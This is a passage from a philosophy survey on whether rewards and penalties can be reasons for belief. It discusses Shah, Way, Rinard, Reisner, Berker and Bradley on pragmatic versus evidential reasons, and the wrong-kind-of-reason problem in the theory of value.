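This depends on how broadly we describe the ability. Beth has no general ability to go to places for the reason that there is a surprise party for her there, so a very narrow description would rule out her reason too. It would also rule out reasons that seem ordinary. The iron in spinach is a reason for Elliot to eat it, even if he lacks the concept of iron and so couldn't eat it for that reason. Way and Whiting propose that the description should match the explanation of why the fact is a reason. The party is a reason for Beth to go home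 because going home would promote something she loves, and she often does things because they promote something she loves.

A pragmatist can use this proposal too. On the pragmatist's view, Jane's better chance of survival is a reason to believe because believing would benefit her, and Jane does many things because they would benefit her. Way and Whiting reply that she has this ability with actions but not with attitudes. They are right, but a pragmatist will ask why the difference between actions and attitudes matters when the difference between a party and a bowling alley does not. Believing differs from acting much more than one outing differs from another, so the reply isn't arbitrary. But it relies on the view that the reasons for beliefs and for actions are of different kinds, which is close to what the sceptic is trying to prove.

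Sceptics could instead narrow the principle. Beth can't act on her reason because learning about it would destroy it, whereas you know about the demon's offer and still can't believe for the money. Perhaps reasons must be able to guide us once we know about them, unless knowing about them would destroy them. This would rule out the money as a reason to believe without ruling out the party as a reason for Beth, but sceptics would need to explain why some reasons must be able to guide us if others need not.

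Philosophers still disagree about reasons that can't motivate, which they often call *elusive*. *Normative reasons and motivational capacities* defends them against recent objections and concludes that we should not explain reasons in terms of what can motivate people. *Explanationism About Reasons and Guidance* (2026) argues that if reasons are facts that explain what someone ought to do, then there are some reasons the agent could never be aware of. Philosophers often think that this theory excludes elusive reasons.

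### From whether to believe it to whether it is true

In 2006 Nishi Shah offered an argument meant to explain why we can't believe something for a reward. Suppose you are wondering whether to believe that your neighbours are away. You check whether their car is in the drive and whether their lights are on. You decide whether to believe that they are away by working out whether they are away. Philosophers call this feature of deliberation *transparency*.

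Shah thinks that transparency comes from the concept of belief. Anyone who asks whether to *believe* something, and understands the question, accepts that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who starts to consider how pleasant the belief would be is no longer answering that question. Hopes and fears can still affect what we believe, and wishful thinking is common, but it doesn't work by supplying premises when we deliberate about what to believe.

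1. To settle whether to believe a claim by deliberating, you have to settle whether the claim is true.
2. A fact is a reason to believe a claim only if it could lead you to believe it by serving as a premise in that deliberation.
3. Only evidence can serve as a premise in deliberation about whether a claim is true.
4. So only evidence can be a reason to believe.

The second premise is another version of the principle that reasons must be able to guide us, so the dispute about elusive reasons applies to it too. The third premise has a separate problem. Alex Worsnip, in *From Impossibility to Evidentialism?* (2021), points out that people can directly and consciously form beliefs in response to things that are not good evidence at all. At most, they can't respond to things they themselves consider irrelevant to whether the claim is true. For example, a gambler who has just seen five reds in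 a row at roulette may deliberate from them and conclude that black is due, even though they are not evidence for this.

To allow for the gambler, the third premise has to be that only what you *take* to be evidence can serve as a premise. The argument then shows only that a reason to believe must be something you could take to be evidence, and people can take almost anything to be evidence. Someone who supposes that demons pay only for true beliefs might infer from the offer that the number of stars is even. This person would believe it because of the money, so the argument would not exclude the money as a reason to believe. The same example is a problem for the claim that nobody can believe something for the reason that they would earn a thousand pounds.

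Sceptics have a good reply about rewards. The person in this example is influenced by the money as a sign of what is true, and would be influenced just as much if the demon had offered it to someone else. Pragmatists hold that the money is a reason because it would be good to have, but this person isn't responding to that. Way and Whiting, who cite Shah here, hold that a reason must be able to guide us *as* a reason. They imagine someone who sees a web in the window and infers that there is a spider nearby, but only because this person would infer that from any premises about spiders. The web is evidence of a spider, but the person isn't responding to it as evidence. A sceptic can likewise say that nobody responds to the demon's money as a benefit.

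This reply is less helpful to evidentialists, who also have to say that the five reds are no reason to believe that black is due. They can't explain this by saying that it is impossible to respond to the reds as evidence, because the gambler does. They could say that a reason to believe a claim has to be a real sign that it is true. But this is a claim about what *ought* to guide belief, and pragmatists will ask for an argument for it that doesn't rely on what people can or can't do. Worsnip concludes that the standard arguments from impossibility to evidentialism fail.

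A pragmatist might also object to the first premise. Someone who has just heard the demon's offer could ask "Should I believe that the number of stars is even?" and mean "Would this be a good belief to have?" Sceptics reply, with Hieronymi, that this is a different question from whether to believe it. Transparency shows that people deciding whether to believe something usually ask whether it is true. It is less clear that transparency prevents a question about a belief's benefits from ever being a question about what to believe.

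### How reasons pass from one thing to another

Way's argument in *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason* (2012) is about how a reason for one thing becomes a reason for another, and does not depend on what anyone is able to do. If you have a reason to do something, the fact that something else would help you do it is a reason to do that as well. For example, a reason to catch a train is also a reason to call a taxi, if a taxi would help you catch it.

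Reasons for belief carry over differently. If you have good evidence that the number of stars is a multiple of four, you also have good reason to believe that it is even, because every multiple of four is even. But the evidence is not a reason to take a pill that would make you believe either claim. By contrast, if the demon pays you only for believing that the number is a multiple of four, the money is a reason to take a pill that would make you believe this, but no reason to believe that the number is even, since the demon doesn't pay for that.

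Desires show the same contrast. If your crops are dying, you have a reason to want rain, and so a reason to want the clouds that would bring it. Suppose instead that a demon will hurt you unless you desire a saucer of mud, and that you could get some mud by digging up the lawn. The threat gives you no reason to want to dig up the lawn, because having the mud wouldn't satisfy the demon. It does give you a reason to want to meet a hypnotist who could make you desire the mud.

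1. Ordinary reasons for a belief or desire pass to the consequences of the belief, or to the means of getting what you desire, but not to the means of getting yourself into that state of mind.
2. Rewards for a belief or desire pass to the means of getting yourself into the state, but not to the consequences of the belief or the means of getting what you desire.
3. Reasons to want a state of mind, or to bring it about, pass on in the same way as rewards.
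4. The best explanation is that rewards are reasons to want the state or bring it about, and not reasons for the state itself.

The first premise needs a qualification. If you learn that a card is black, the chance that it is the king of spades rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. The king of spades is a king, but the chance that the card is a king is still 1 in 13. So something can be a reason to believe a claim without being a reason to believe what follows from it. But what follows from a claim is always at least as probable as the claim. Evidence that makes a claim probable enough to believe therefore makes its consequences probable enough too, and no such rule holds for rewards.

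A pragmatist can accept the contrast and explain it differently. If the money is a reason to believe that the number of stars is even, and the pill would help you to believe it, then the general principle about means implies that you have a reason to take the pill. Evidence doesn't fit the principle, since evidence for a claim gives you no reason to take a pill that would make you believe it. The sceptic explains this by saying that the principle covers reasons for actions and for wanting things, but not reasons for belief. The pragmatist can say instead that it covers reasons that come from the value of doing something or being in some state, which include the money but not evidence.

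Both explanations fit the examples, and the pragmatist's doesn't seem much more complicated. But it implies that a single belief can have two sets of reasons that behave quite differently, one of which behaves just like reasons for action. A sceptic will say that the reasons in that set behave that way because they are reasons for action. This gives scepticism some support, though a pragmatist who already thinks there are two kinds of reason for belief should expect the two kinds to behave differently.

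### With and without a hypnotist

On the sceptical view, the demon's offer leaves you with an ordinary practical decision. Suppose a hypnotist charges £200 and has an even chance of making you believe that the number of stars is even. The expected gain is ½ × £1,000 − £200 = £300, so you have good reason to go, unless your dislike of having an unsupported belief outweighs that gain. If there is no hypnotist, you could look for evidence on one side and avoid evidence on the other, as Persson suggests.

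Both sides can recommend the hypnotist, but they disagree about whether you have a reason for the belief that the hypnosis gives you. A sceptic thinks that you were right to go, but that the resulting belief has nothing in its favour. You may also have a reason to avoid thinking about it too hard before the demon rewards you. Parfit describes the same combination in the torture example, though it may seem odd to approve of the visit and not of the belief it was for. The combination is harder to accept when the stakes are much higher, as they are with Andrew Reisner's demon, who will end the world unless you have a certain belief. A sceptic has to say that you should do almost anything to get the belief and that you still have no reason to believe it.

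If you have no means of getting the belief, there may be nothing for you to do. Suppose that Jane has no hypnotist, no pill and no way to find encouraging evidence. If we have reasons to do only what we can do, she has no reason to bring the belief about. A sceptic can still say that she has a reason to want to believe that she will survive, and to be glad if she does believe it. On this view, if she goes on doubting it, she is unlucky but isn't failing to respond to any reason for belief. A pragmatist who thinks that reasons need not be able to guide us can say that she has a reason to believe but can't respond to it.

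The pragmatist and the sceptic would also differently describe a patient who has the same illness and evidence but believes through wishful thinking that she will survive. The pragmatist would say that she has some reason to believe this. The sceptic would say that the belief does her good, as growing taller would do Jessica good, but that she has no more reason to believe it than Jane does.

A demon could pay only people who believe without ever having wanted to. The sceptic would say that you still have a reason to want the belief, since it would earn you money if you came to have it in the right way. But wanting it would lose you the money, which is a reason to want not to want it. A sceptic has to treat rewards and penalties for desires in the same way as those for beliefs, so each reward or penalty for a desire becomes a reason for a further desire about that desire. This is complicated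 but not circular, and few offers would require more than one or two steps.

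## The view that a reward can be a reason for the attitude itself

Pragmatists agree that Jane Doe's better chance of survival is a reason for her to believe that she will survive, but they disagree about what else can be a reason for belief. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) contrasts Susanna Rinard's pragmatism with a moderate kind, on which evidence and benefits can both be reasons for belief. It counts Andrew Reisner, Miriam McCormick, Stephanie Leary and Christopher Howard among the moderates.

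They also differ about which side has to make its case. Reisner, in *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief* (2008), says that strict evidentialism is still the default view in much of the debate, and mainly tries to make room for an alternative. Rinard, in *Equal Treatment for Belief* (2019), doubts that evidentialism deserves this status. Many people think we should have faith in God or in our friends beyond what the evidence supports, and some psychologists recommend beliefs because they are good for the believer. Rinard, a former evidentialist, thinks that neither side has an argument that ought to persuade the other. She instead compares the drawbacks of each view.

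### Equal treatment

Rinard proposes that we answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" She first illustrated this with a raincoat in *No Exception for Belief* (2017). If it is rational to wear one just when wearing it maximises expected value, then it is rational to believe something just when believing it maximises expected value. Equal treatment requires only that the same standard apply to belief as to everything else, whether or not that standard is maximising expected value.

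The "should" Rinard has in mind is the one that settles a decision. If you are wondering whether to live in the country and conclude that you should, you have answered your question. On her account, we can decide about things we control only indirectly. Living in the country isn't a bodily movement, and you control it only through other things you do, yet people deliberate about it all the time. Many beliefs are also under our indirect control, so they can be up for decision too. Others, such as the belief that there is a chair in front of you, are no more up to you than a sneeze, and equal treatment doesn't imply anything about whether you should have them.

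On this view, evidence for a claim is still usually a reason to believe it, because true beliefs usually help us get what we want. According to Syndicate's symposium on her book *Believing Against the Evidence*, McCormick similarly holds that we should normally form beliefs on good evidence, and traces this to the practical value of truth. On such a view, it is unsurprising that a belief can sometimes be worth having for other reasons.

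Rinard's first argument is that equal treatment is simpler. An evidentialist needs one theory of what to do and another of what to believe, and has to explain why belief is an exception. Singh replies in *Evidentialism Doesn’t Make an Exception for Belief* that belief is not an exception, because the rationality of every attitude depends on reasons of the right kind for it. For belief these are evidence, just as for fear they are facts about danger, whatever the rewards for either attitude. Singh's theory is also uniform, but it groups belief with fear and admiration, while Rinard groups it with actions such as wearing a raincoat. Rinard suspects that equal treatment is true of emotions too, and that someone should sometimes avoid anger at a real injustice because the anger would make things worse. Simplicity alone doesn't seem to decide between these groupings.

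#### The pill and the two captains

Her second argument concerns what sceptics say about beneficial beliefs. Suppose a pill would make an athlete believe, against the evidence, that she will win, and that this belief would greatly improve her performance. Many sceptics would say that she should take the pill but should not have the belief. She can't take the pill and also avoid the belief. Yet if she ought to do each, it seems to follow that she ought to do both, and nobody can be required to do the impossible.

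A sceptic can deny that being required to do each of two things always means being required to do both. If you have promised Anna that you will go to a party and promised Lisa that you won't, perhaps you ought to keep each promise although you can't keep both. Rinard thinks you should simply break one. She grants that this is open to dispute, but says that generating such dilemmas makes a theory worse, because it is little help to be told to do two things you can't do together.

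Some sceptics avoid the dilemma by saying that the athlete should only *try* to have the belief, or want it, since she could do that without ending up with the belief. Rinard replies with a story about two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue the miners in a mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has any evidence either way. Both captains try. Captain Merriweather succeeds and his miners live, while Captain Bellwether fails and his die. Rinard thinks the sceptics judge the captains backwards, since they seem committed to saying that Bellwether did everything he should, because he tried to believe and didn't believe, and that Merriweather went wrong by succeeding.

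It is an odd way to describe Merriweather. But the story doesn't give enough detail to support Rinard's own verdict that Bellwether failed to do as he should. She holds that we should do only what is an option for us. If Bellwether tried as hard as he could and was unable to believe, then believing wasn't an option for him. He was unlucky, and equal treatment gives no grounds for criticising him either. The two views clearly disagree only about Merriweather, and a sceptic can say that his belief was unsupported and that he was right to get himself to have it. This brings back the dilemma about the pill, which I take to be the more serious problem.

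### Believing for a practical reason

Pragmatists also need to answer the charge that nobody can believe something for the sake of a reward. Leary (2017) replies that people can, so belief and action do not differ in this respect, and the supposed difference cannot show that only actions have practical reasons. Rinard agrees and gives examples of how it might happen.

Suppose you see a police car and slow down to avoid a ticket. You slow down by pressing the brake, but you still slow down *for the reason* that you would otherwise get a ticket. Now suppose the Inquisition will execute you unless you hold a certain belief, and you take a pill that gives you the belief. Rinard says you believe in order to avoid death, just as you slowed down in order to avoid a ticket. In both cases you respond to the reason by doing something else, which is pressing the brake in the first case and taking the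 pill in the second.

This assumes that the pill could give you a belief without making you think that the evidence supports it. Rinard thinks it could, since someone with a phobia may be sure that the plane will crash while admitting that the evidence is against it. But her *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019) partly responds to the worry that earlier pragmatist replies depended on this assumption. She argues that even if belief does require apparent evidence, the evidence might be only the means of coming to believe. When you count to ten to calm down, the counting causes your calm, but your reason for calming down is that you would otherwise do something you would regret. Similarly, you might go to church to save your marriage, find what looks like evidence for God there, and come to believe because of it. Rinard would say that the evidence caused the belief and that your marriage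 was your reason for it.

Evidence might also make a belief possible without forcing it on you. Someone who can swallow cod liver oil only in orange juice still drinks the oil for their health, not for the juice. Suppose a friend who promised to stop smoking is seen buying cigarettes and says they were for an uncle. You could accept this or doubt it. If doubting it would end the friendship, Rinard thinks you can choose to accept it for that reason.

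The example of the friend is the most convincing, but it works only when the evidence leaves room for choice, as in Jackson's defence of the wager. The comparison with driving covers more cases but is less secure. While you are slowing down, you keep your foot on the brake because you want to avoid a ticket, and you would probably speed up again if the police car turned off. Once the pill has worked, the belief could last even if the Inquisition left. A sceptic can say that your reason explains why you took the pill, but that nothing about the belief now depends on it. Rinard answers that forgetting a reason doesn't stop it from being yours. You might put on absorbing music to relax, forget why you did so, and still be listening to relax. This seems right about the music, perhaps because listening is something you are still doing.

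### Reisner's demon

Reisner's best-known case is designed to block the sceptic's usual reply. A demon gives you credible evidence that a claim is false and will blow up the world unless you believe the claim. The sceptic can reply that you have reason to see a hypnotist who could make you believe it, but no reason to believe it. Reisner then adds that the demon will also blow up the world if you do anything to bring the belief about. Now you have no reason to see the hypnotist, and according to the sceptic you still have no reason to believe the claim. Reisner concludes that sceptics must accept that, in some circumstances, a person who did and believed only what they had reason to would cause the world to end when they could have prevented it.

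Richard Chappell discussed the case in his blog post *Who has intuitions about whether there are state-given reasons?* (2009) and denied that this is a problem. The belief would save the world, so it makes sense to want yourself to have it. If the demon forbids that desire too, it makes sense to want not to have the desire, as it did with the demon who rewarded only people who had never wanted the belief. This further desire might also set the demon off, but that wouldn't show that what you wanted was not worth wanting. Chappell points out that a demon could threaten to destroy the world unless you are irrational, and everyone should agree that it would then be much better to be irrational. When he says that there is no reason for the belief, he means only that the belief is irrational, not that being rational matters more than saving the world.

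Reisner replied in the comments under the post that the point about desires had made him rethink his objection. He now objected that, on the sceptic's view, you have most reason to want the belief even when wanting it will end the world, and the destruction can never be a reason against wanting it. He also objected that it isn't enough to call the belief good or desirable. If Jill happens to have the belief that saves the world, the sceptic can say that this is a good thing, but not that Jill is as she ought to be. Reisner thinks that only claims about reasons and about what we ought to do or believe can guide us, and that on the sceptic's view all such claims would guide us towards destruction.

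Chappell replies that a reason of Reisner's kind wouldn't guide Jill either. She can't believe the claim at will, and she may not take any steps towards believing it, so if she has the belief, it is through luck or irrationality. I think this is a strong reply to the claim about guidance. Reisner blocks every route to the belief so that the sceptic can't appeal to a reason to act, but this also means that nobody like us could follow the pragmatist's reason. The remaining disagreement is about whether there can be reasons that we are unable to follow. The case would be more damaging to the sceptic if Jill could believe things at will for their benefits. She could then do something to save the world, and the sceptic would have to say either that she had no reason to do it or that believing at will is really an action.

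### Weighing evidence against a reward

If benefits and evidence are both reasons for belief, there should be a way to determine what you ought to believe when they conflict. In another paper from 2008, Reisner proposes that only evidence counts until the practical stakes reach some very high threshold, above which only the stakes count. Being sent to Siberia for atheism might then make no difference to what you ought to believe, while being sent to hell would decide it. In 2020, Howard kept the threshold but used evidence to decide among the attitudes that the stakes don't rule out.

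In *Can we combine practical and epistemic reason?* (Bradley 2023), evidence first fixes a rational credence, and rewards and punishments can then push you away from it, with no threshold. The epistemic penalty for moving is the distance you move multiplied by the strength of your epistemic reason, which depends on how much evidence you have. Two people might both have a credence of 0.2 that God exists, one after years of study and the other because the idea seems implausible. It should take a larger reward or punishment to move the first person.

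The table applies all three proposals to one example, in which your evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in God's existence and God punishes anyone whose credence is too low. The first row uses Bradley's numbers. Reisner's and Howard's proposals concern full belief, so the table extends them to credences and, for illustration, sets their threshold at a punishment of 10.

| Credence needed to avoid punishment | Punishment | Strength of epistemic reason | Reisner | Howard | Bradley |
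|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2, since moving costs 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3, since moving still costs 3 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 30 | Anything from 0.6 up | 0.6 | 0.2, since moving costs 0.4 × 30 = 12 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 5 | Anything from 0.6 up | 0.6 | 0.6, since moving costs 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

Reisner's proposal has an implausible result in the last two rows. The threat rules out credences below 0.6, but it is hard to see why it should make a credence of 0.99 as good as 0.6 when the evidence favours 0.2. Howard's proposal avoids this. Bradley objects that it ignores both how far you have to move your credence and how strong your evidence is, so it gives the same answer in the last two rows. I think Bradley is right that both should matter if the two kinds of reason can be weighed against each other at all.

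Reisner objects to any view on which evidence is weighed against rewards and penalties. Suppose Jones has compelling evidence that Grodno is in Belarus but will suffer for believing it, and the two considerations almost balance. A little more evidence or a slightly larger penalty could then change what he ought to believe. To Reisner, this seems too sensitive to small changes. Bradley answers that the same thing happens whenever reasons are close. If your reasons to give a dollar to charity and to save it are evenly matched, a small improvement in the charity means you ought to give. The numbers in the table are also somewhat arbitrary, but so is any threshold, and Howard argues that every theory with two independent kinds of reason will face this complaint.

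### Berker's combinatorial argument

Selim Berker thinks there is a deeper problem than finding the right numbers. *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* (Berker 2018) starts from what happens when reasons of one kind are evenly balanced. If you have equally good reasons to walk home by the river and through the city, you may do either. Berker calls this *permissive balancing*. But if you have equally good evidence for and against a claim, you may not believe whichever you like and should instead suspend judgement. He calls this *prohibitive balancing*.

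Suppose Berker offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of books in his office is odd, and $1,000 to believe that it is not. If these offers are reasons for belief, they permit you to form either belief and don't require you to suspend judgement, which would earn you nothing. So rewards for belief balance in the way reasons for action do, although they are supposed to be reasons for the same thing as evidence. The sceptic can explain this easily, because on the sceptical view the rewards are reasons for action, namely for bringing the belief about.

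Pragmatists who want to combine evidential and practical reasons can't just add them up. Suppose you have equally strong evidence on both sides and no rewards, or equally large rewards on both sides and no evidence. The totals for belief and disbelief could be the same in both cases, but you should suspend judgement in the first and not in the second, so it matters whether the totals come from evidence or rewards.

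It also doesn't help to count rewards as reasons only when the evidence is tied, a view that some philosophers attribute to Pascal and James. Suppose two equally reliable friends have counted the books, and one says the number is odd while the other says it is even. Berker offers you $1,000 to suspend judgement and a penny more to believe that it is odd. The extra penny surely isn't enough to make you take sides, though an extra million might be. How much extra money it takes seems to depend on how strong the conflicting evidence is.

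Thresholds raise a different problem. Your evidence is again evenly balanced, so you should suspend judgement, but now a demon threatens something terrible if you *believe* the claim. On Reisner's proposal, the evidence no longer counts, and since disbelieving and suspending judgement both avoid the threatened harm, you may disbelieve the claim. It is very odd that a threat against believing something should make it permissible to disbelieve it. Berker considers several repairs and finds each either arbitrary or wrong about further cases. He concludes that it is better to deny that there are practical reasons for belief than to accept such a convoluted way of combining them with evidence.

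Later proposals do better with these examples. Under Howard's proposal, the threat rules out belief, and the balanced evidence then favours suspending judgement over disbelief. Bradley's proposal also gives the result that Berker wants in the case of the two friends. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.5, and believing that the number is odd takes a credence of 0.9, the weight against believing is 0.4 times the strength of the epistemic reason. A penny won't outweigh that, a million dollars might, and the reward needed grows as the evidence gets stronger. So at least one fairly simple rule fits Berker's judgements. However, the rule takes for granted that balanced evidence supports a middling credence, so it doesn't explain why evidence and rewards balance differently, as the sceptic's view does.

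#### Evidence as part of a reason

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper do offer an explanation in *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, which seems to be the best answer to Berker so far. They think that a reason for belief consists of evidence together with a reason to want the truth about the matter. Evidence indicates how likely a belief is to be true, much as a timetable indicates how likely a train is to get you to Leeds, but neither gives you a reason to do anything unless you have a reason to want the truth or to go to Leeds. People usually don't mention their reason to want the truth because they usually have one.

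In their example, Dr Fisch is a fisherman with good evidence that the herring will come early this year. A billionaire offers him $1 million to believe that they will come late. Comparing the evidence with the money is a mistake, like comparing one plan's chance of success with the whole case for another. Suppose the evidence makes an early run 90% likely, a true belief about the timing is worth V dollars to him, and we can multiply the probability by that value. Believing "early" is then worth 0.9V, and believing "late" is worth 0.1V plus $1 million. He has more reason to believe "early" only if V is more than $1.25 million, which is possible if his livelihood depends on being right.

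This account also makes sense of the different kinds of balancing. If a false belief is worse than a true one is good, with a loss of 2 for error and a gain of 1 for truth, then believing something that is 50% likely has an expected value of ½ − 1 = −½. Suspending judgement is better because its value is zero. Balanced evidence therefore seems to prohibit belief when we take the aim of truth for granted and consider only the probabilities, but reasons for belief, like reasons for action, depend on what is at stake.

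An unwelcome consequence of this account is that if you have no reason to care whether the number of herring in the Pacific is even, no amount of evidence is a reason to believe that it is. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper accept this, but add that it would still be a mistake to believe it without evidence. A small bribe could also outweigh the evidence on a sufficiently dull question, although they think the bribe would usually not be worth the effort of deceiving yourself. They are sympathetic to the idea that the million dollars is a reason for the belief itself, but say their theory doesn't settle whether it is that or only a reason to bring the belief about. They show that Berker's contrast is no obstacle to practical reasons for belief, but not that there are any such reasons, so their account is not quite a defence of pragmatism.

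Berker's argument also causes difficulties for some sceptics. If two equally good friends are standing for the same post, you should want each of them to win, rather than pick one and hope that she wins. Similarly, if you could earn $1,000 either for believing that the number of books is odd or for believing that it isn't, you should want both beliefs equally. But equal rewards seem to let you pick either belief, so they don't behave like reasons to want a belief. Berker concludes that sceptics should treat a reward as a reason to bring the belief about. This counts against Parfit's emphasis on wanting the belief, and against Chappell's reply to Reisner, which relies on that emphasis.

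### One "ought" or two

Pragmatists who want a single answer to the question of what to believe can get one in two ways. Rinard counts only practical considerations, and holds that evidence matters because truth is useful. Barry Maguire and Jack Woods take a related view in *The Game of Belief* (2020). They accept that belief has a distinctively epistemic standard of correctness, but think that practical reasons also bear on what to believe. What is correct can then differ from what you should do, as when a demon threatens you into making an incorrect chess move.

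Rinard's version has clear but sometimes surprising implications. Suppose you know that a reception includes more women who teach English than women who teach mathematics, and you meet a woman there about whom you know nothing else. The evidence favours her teaching English. Rinard says that if being more confident that she teaches English would harm her or other people, that is a reason not to be more confident. Many people would prefer to say that you shouldn't treat her differently because of that confidence. Rinard answers that it may be impossible to have such beliefs without sometimes acting on them. Berker adds that anyone who recognises only practical reasons must explain why balanced evidence seems to require us to suspend judgement, and that the obvious explanation faces the problems he finds in the weighing views. Adam Shmidt replies, in *Discussion Note* (2020), that such a pragmatist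 should deny that reasons for belief balance differently from reasons for action.

Reisner, Howard and Leary also want a single answer, but they let evidence count in its own right. This exposes them to Rinard's pill argument. Suppose someone will pay you $5 to believe something you have strong evidence against, and you can believe it only by taking a pill. Evidence about the claim is no reason against swallowing a pill, so you should take it for the $5. But that evidence is a reason against the belief, and it easily outweighs the $5, so you shouldn't have the belief the pill will give you. Moderate pragmatists like these three therefore face the dilemma that was supposed to count against the sceptic.

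One reply is that epistemic reasons apply to actions too, so they can count against taking the pill. Leary explains in *Epistemic Reasons for Action* why this is awkward. If there are epistemic reasons for action, pragmatists have to explain why epistemic reasons do so much to determine what we ought to believe, all things considered, and so little to determine what we ought to do. If there are none, pragmatists have to explain why practical reasons apply to both beliefs and actions while epistemic reasons apply only to beliefs.

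Other pragmatists deny that there is a single answer to what you ought to believe. Richard Feldman holds that there is something you ought to believe given your evidence and something you ought to believe given your interests, but no further fact about what you *just plain* ought to believe. Bradley offers his weighing theory to those who want one, but defends a view like Feldman's in *Reasons for Belief in Context* (2023). He argues that "ought" is always relative to a goal, so we have epistemic reasons given the goal of believing truly and practical reasons given the goal of satisfying our desires. On this view, evidentialists and pragmatists no longer disagree once we specify the goal.

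If there are two separate standards, we don't have to weigh them against each other, but Berker thinks this still leaves something to explain. If you want to read up on impeachment and two libraries are equally good, you may go to either, even though your aim is entirely epistemic. So the epistemic standard alone can't explain prohibitive balancing, which seems to have something to do with belief. The view also leaves Jane Doe, who wanted to know what to believe, with two answers and no way to choose between them. Feldman would say that there is no better answer.

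In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) give practical considerations a smaller role, which avoids much of this conflict. Like Jackson, they rely on the idea that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude. Practical considerations can then affect how much evidence we demand before believing something, without changing whether the belief is epistemically justified. This would let you believe that a friend will finish a difficult doctorate when the evidence leaves it open. It doesn't help Jane if her evidence rules out recovery. Nor does it help anyone facing Reisner's demon, because their evidence already counts against the belief.

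## How to tell the right kind of reason from the wrong kind

Sceptics and pragmatists both need to explain how the demon's thousand pounds differs from evidence. Saying that the money is not evidence doesn't explain enough, because the same contrast appears for attitudes other than belief. A neighbour's generosity is an ordinary reason to admire her, but a payment for admiring her seems odd in the same way as a payment for a belief. Philosophers began to look for a general way to distinguish the two kinds of reason because a theory of value depended on it.

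### Demons and the theory of value

A good painting's colours and composition give you reasons to admire it. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that its goodness is not a further reason. On this *buck-passing account*, calling the painting valuable just means that it has other properties that give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways. Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing had suggested similar accounts much earlier. Lang (2008), in *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, explains that the account is appealing because, if value is a matter of reasons, we have one puzzling thing to understand rather than two, and we needn't ask why value should make a difference to what we do.

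In its simplest form, the account is that something is good if and only if it has properties, other than being good, that give us reason to value it for its own sake. The account concerns the value that something has in itself, not as a means to something else.

The demon who threatens you unless you value a saucer of mud comes from a 2000 book review by Roger Crisp. If the threat is a reason to value the mud for its own sake, the formula implies that the mud is good.

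In the same year, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson raised the difficulty for emotions, using ordinary cases. A joke can be funny even when it is wrong to laugh at it, and a person can be enviable even when it is very much in your interest not to envy them. D'Arms and Jacobson called it the *moralistic fallacy* to infer that an emotion is unfitting from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. If they are right, anyone who explains value in terms of reasons has to set aside some moral reasons, as well as bribes and threats.

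Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen added harder cases in 2004. One demon demands that you admire him, and another demands that you admire him for his determination to punish you if you don't. Other cases involve no demon. For example, hedonists think that only pleasure is good for its own sake, but people may get more pleasure if they also value friendship for its own sake. Hedonists would then have a reason to value friendship for its own sake without having to conclude that it is good in itself.

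Schroeder (2008) argues in *Value and the Right Kind of Reason* that giving up the buck-passing account would not remove the problem. Whatever we think about goodness in general, being admirable must have something to do with admiration. It seems to depend on whether people ought to admire the thing, in some sense of "ought", since it doesn't depend on whether they can or often do. The same is true of being enviable, contemptible or scary. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why a demon can't make himself admirable by threatening people.

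Schroeder thinks it isn't enough to say that threats don't affect what is fitting, because fittingness itself seems to depend on weighing reasons, and we need to know which reasons to weigh. For example, if Mary is more steadfast than Claire, she is more admirable, other things being equal, but Claire may be more admirable overall if she has accomplished far more. This suggests that fittingness depends on weighing reasons but doesn't prove it, because factors can combine without being reasons. A parcel's length and width together determine how big it is, but they aren't reasons for anything.

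### Where the reason comes from

Restricting the formula to properties of the object excludes no reasons because, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen pointed out, any fact about an attitude yields a fact about its object. The first demon's threat seems to give a state-given reason rather than an object-given one, since it concerns the effects of valuing the mud rather than the mud itself. But if valuing the mud would save you from punishment, then the mud has the property of being such that valuing it would save you from punishment.

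Philip Stratton-Lake replied that you have only one reason, under two descriptions, and that the description in terms of the mud just restates the other. Lang agrees that there is only one reason, but thinks this doesn't help, since the formula requires only a property of the mud and the mud has one. Stratton-Lake could add that the mud has this property only because of what valuing it would do, so the fact about the attitude is more basic. This seems right, but it doesn't help with the demon who wants you to admire him for his threat, because the threat is an ordinary fact about him.

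Jonas Olson proposed that properties that refer to attitudes, even implicitly, can't provide the right kind of reason. This deals with the mud and both demons, but it excludes too much. Someone who doesn't care about being admired may be more admirable for it, and someone who responds to love with love may be more lovable. Both properties refer to attitudes, yet both seem to provide the right kind of reason.

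For the demons who want admiration, Stratton-Lake looked instead at whether a reason derives from another reason. You have a reason to admire such a demon only because you have a reason to avoid suffering. Stratton-Lake suggested that a reason counts towards value only if it is neither instrumental nor derivative. Lang's counterexample is a demon who sincerely repents, compensates his victims and devotes his life to protecting the innocent from other demons. He now seems admirable partly because of the good he does for others, so our reasons to admire him seem derivative too. Stratton-Lake might answer that he meant to exclude only reasons that derive from the good effects of *the admiration*.

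That answer would bring him close to Lang's own test. According to Lang, a property gives you the right kind of reason for an attitude only if it would still give you a reason for that attitude even if having the attitude didn't benefit us. Without the punishment, you would have no reason to value the mud or admire the unreformed demons. The reformed demon's good works would still be a reason to admire him, since they don't depend on your admiration. The person who responds to love with love is a less obvious case, because being loved in return may benefit you. Lang distinguishes falling in love with her from a disinterested appreciation of how lovable she is, which may not benefit you.

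The test needs a small change so that it ignores an attitude's benefits to anyone, not just to the person who has it. A demon might threaten to torture a stranger unless you admire the demon, and the benefit of your admiration would then go to the stranger.

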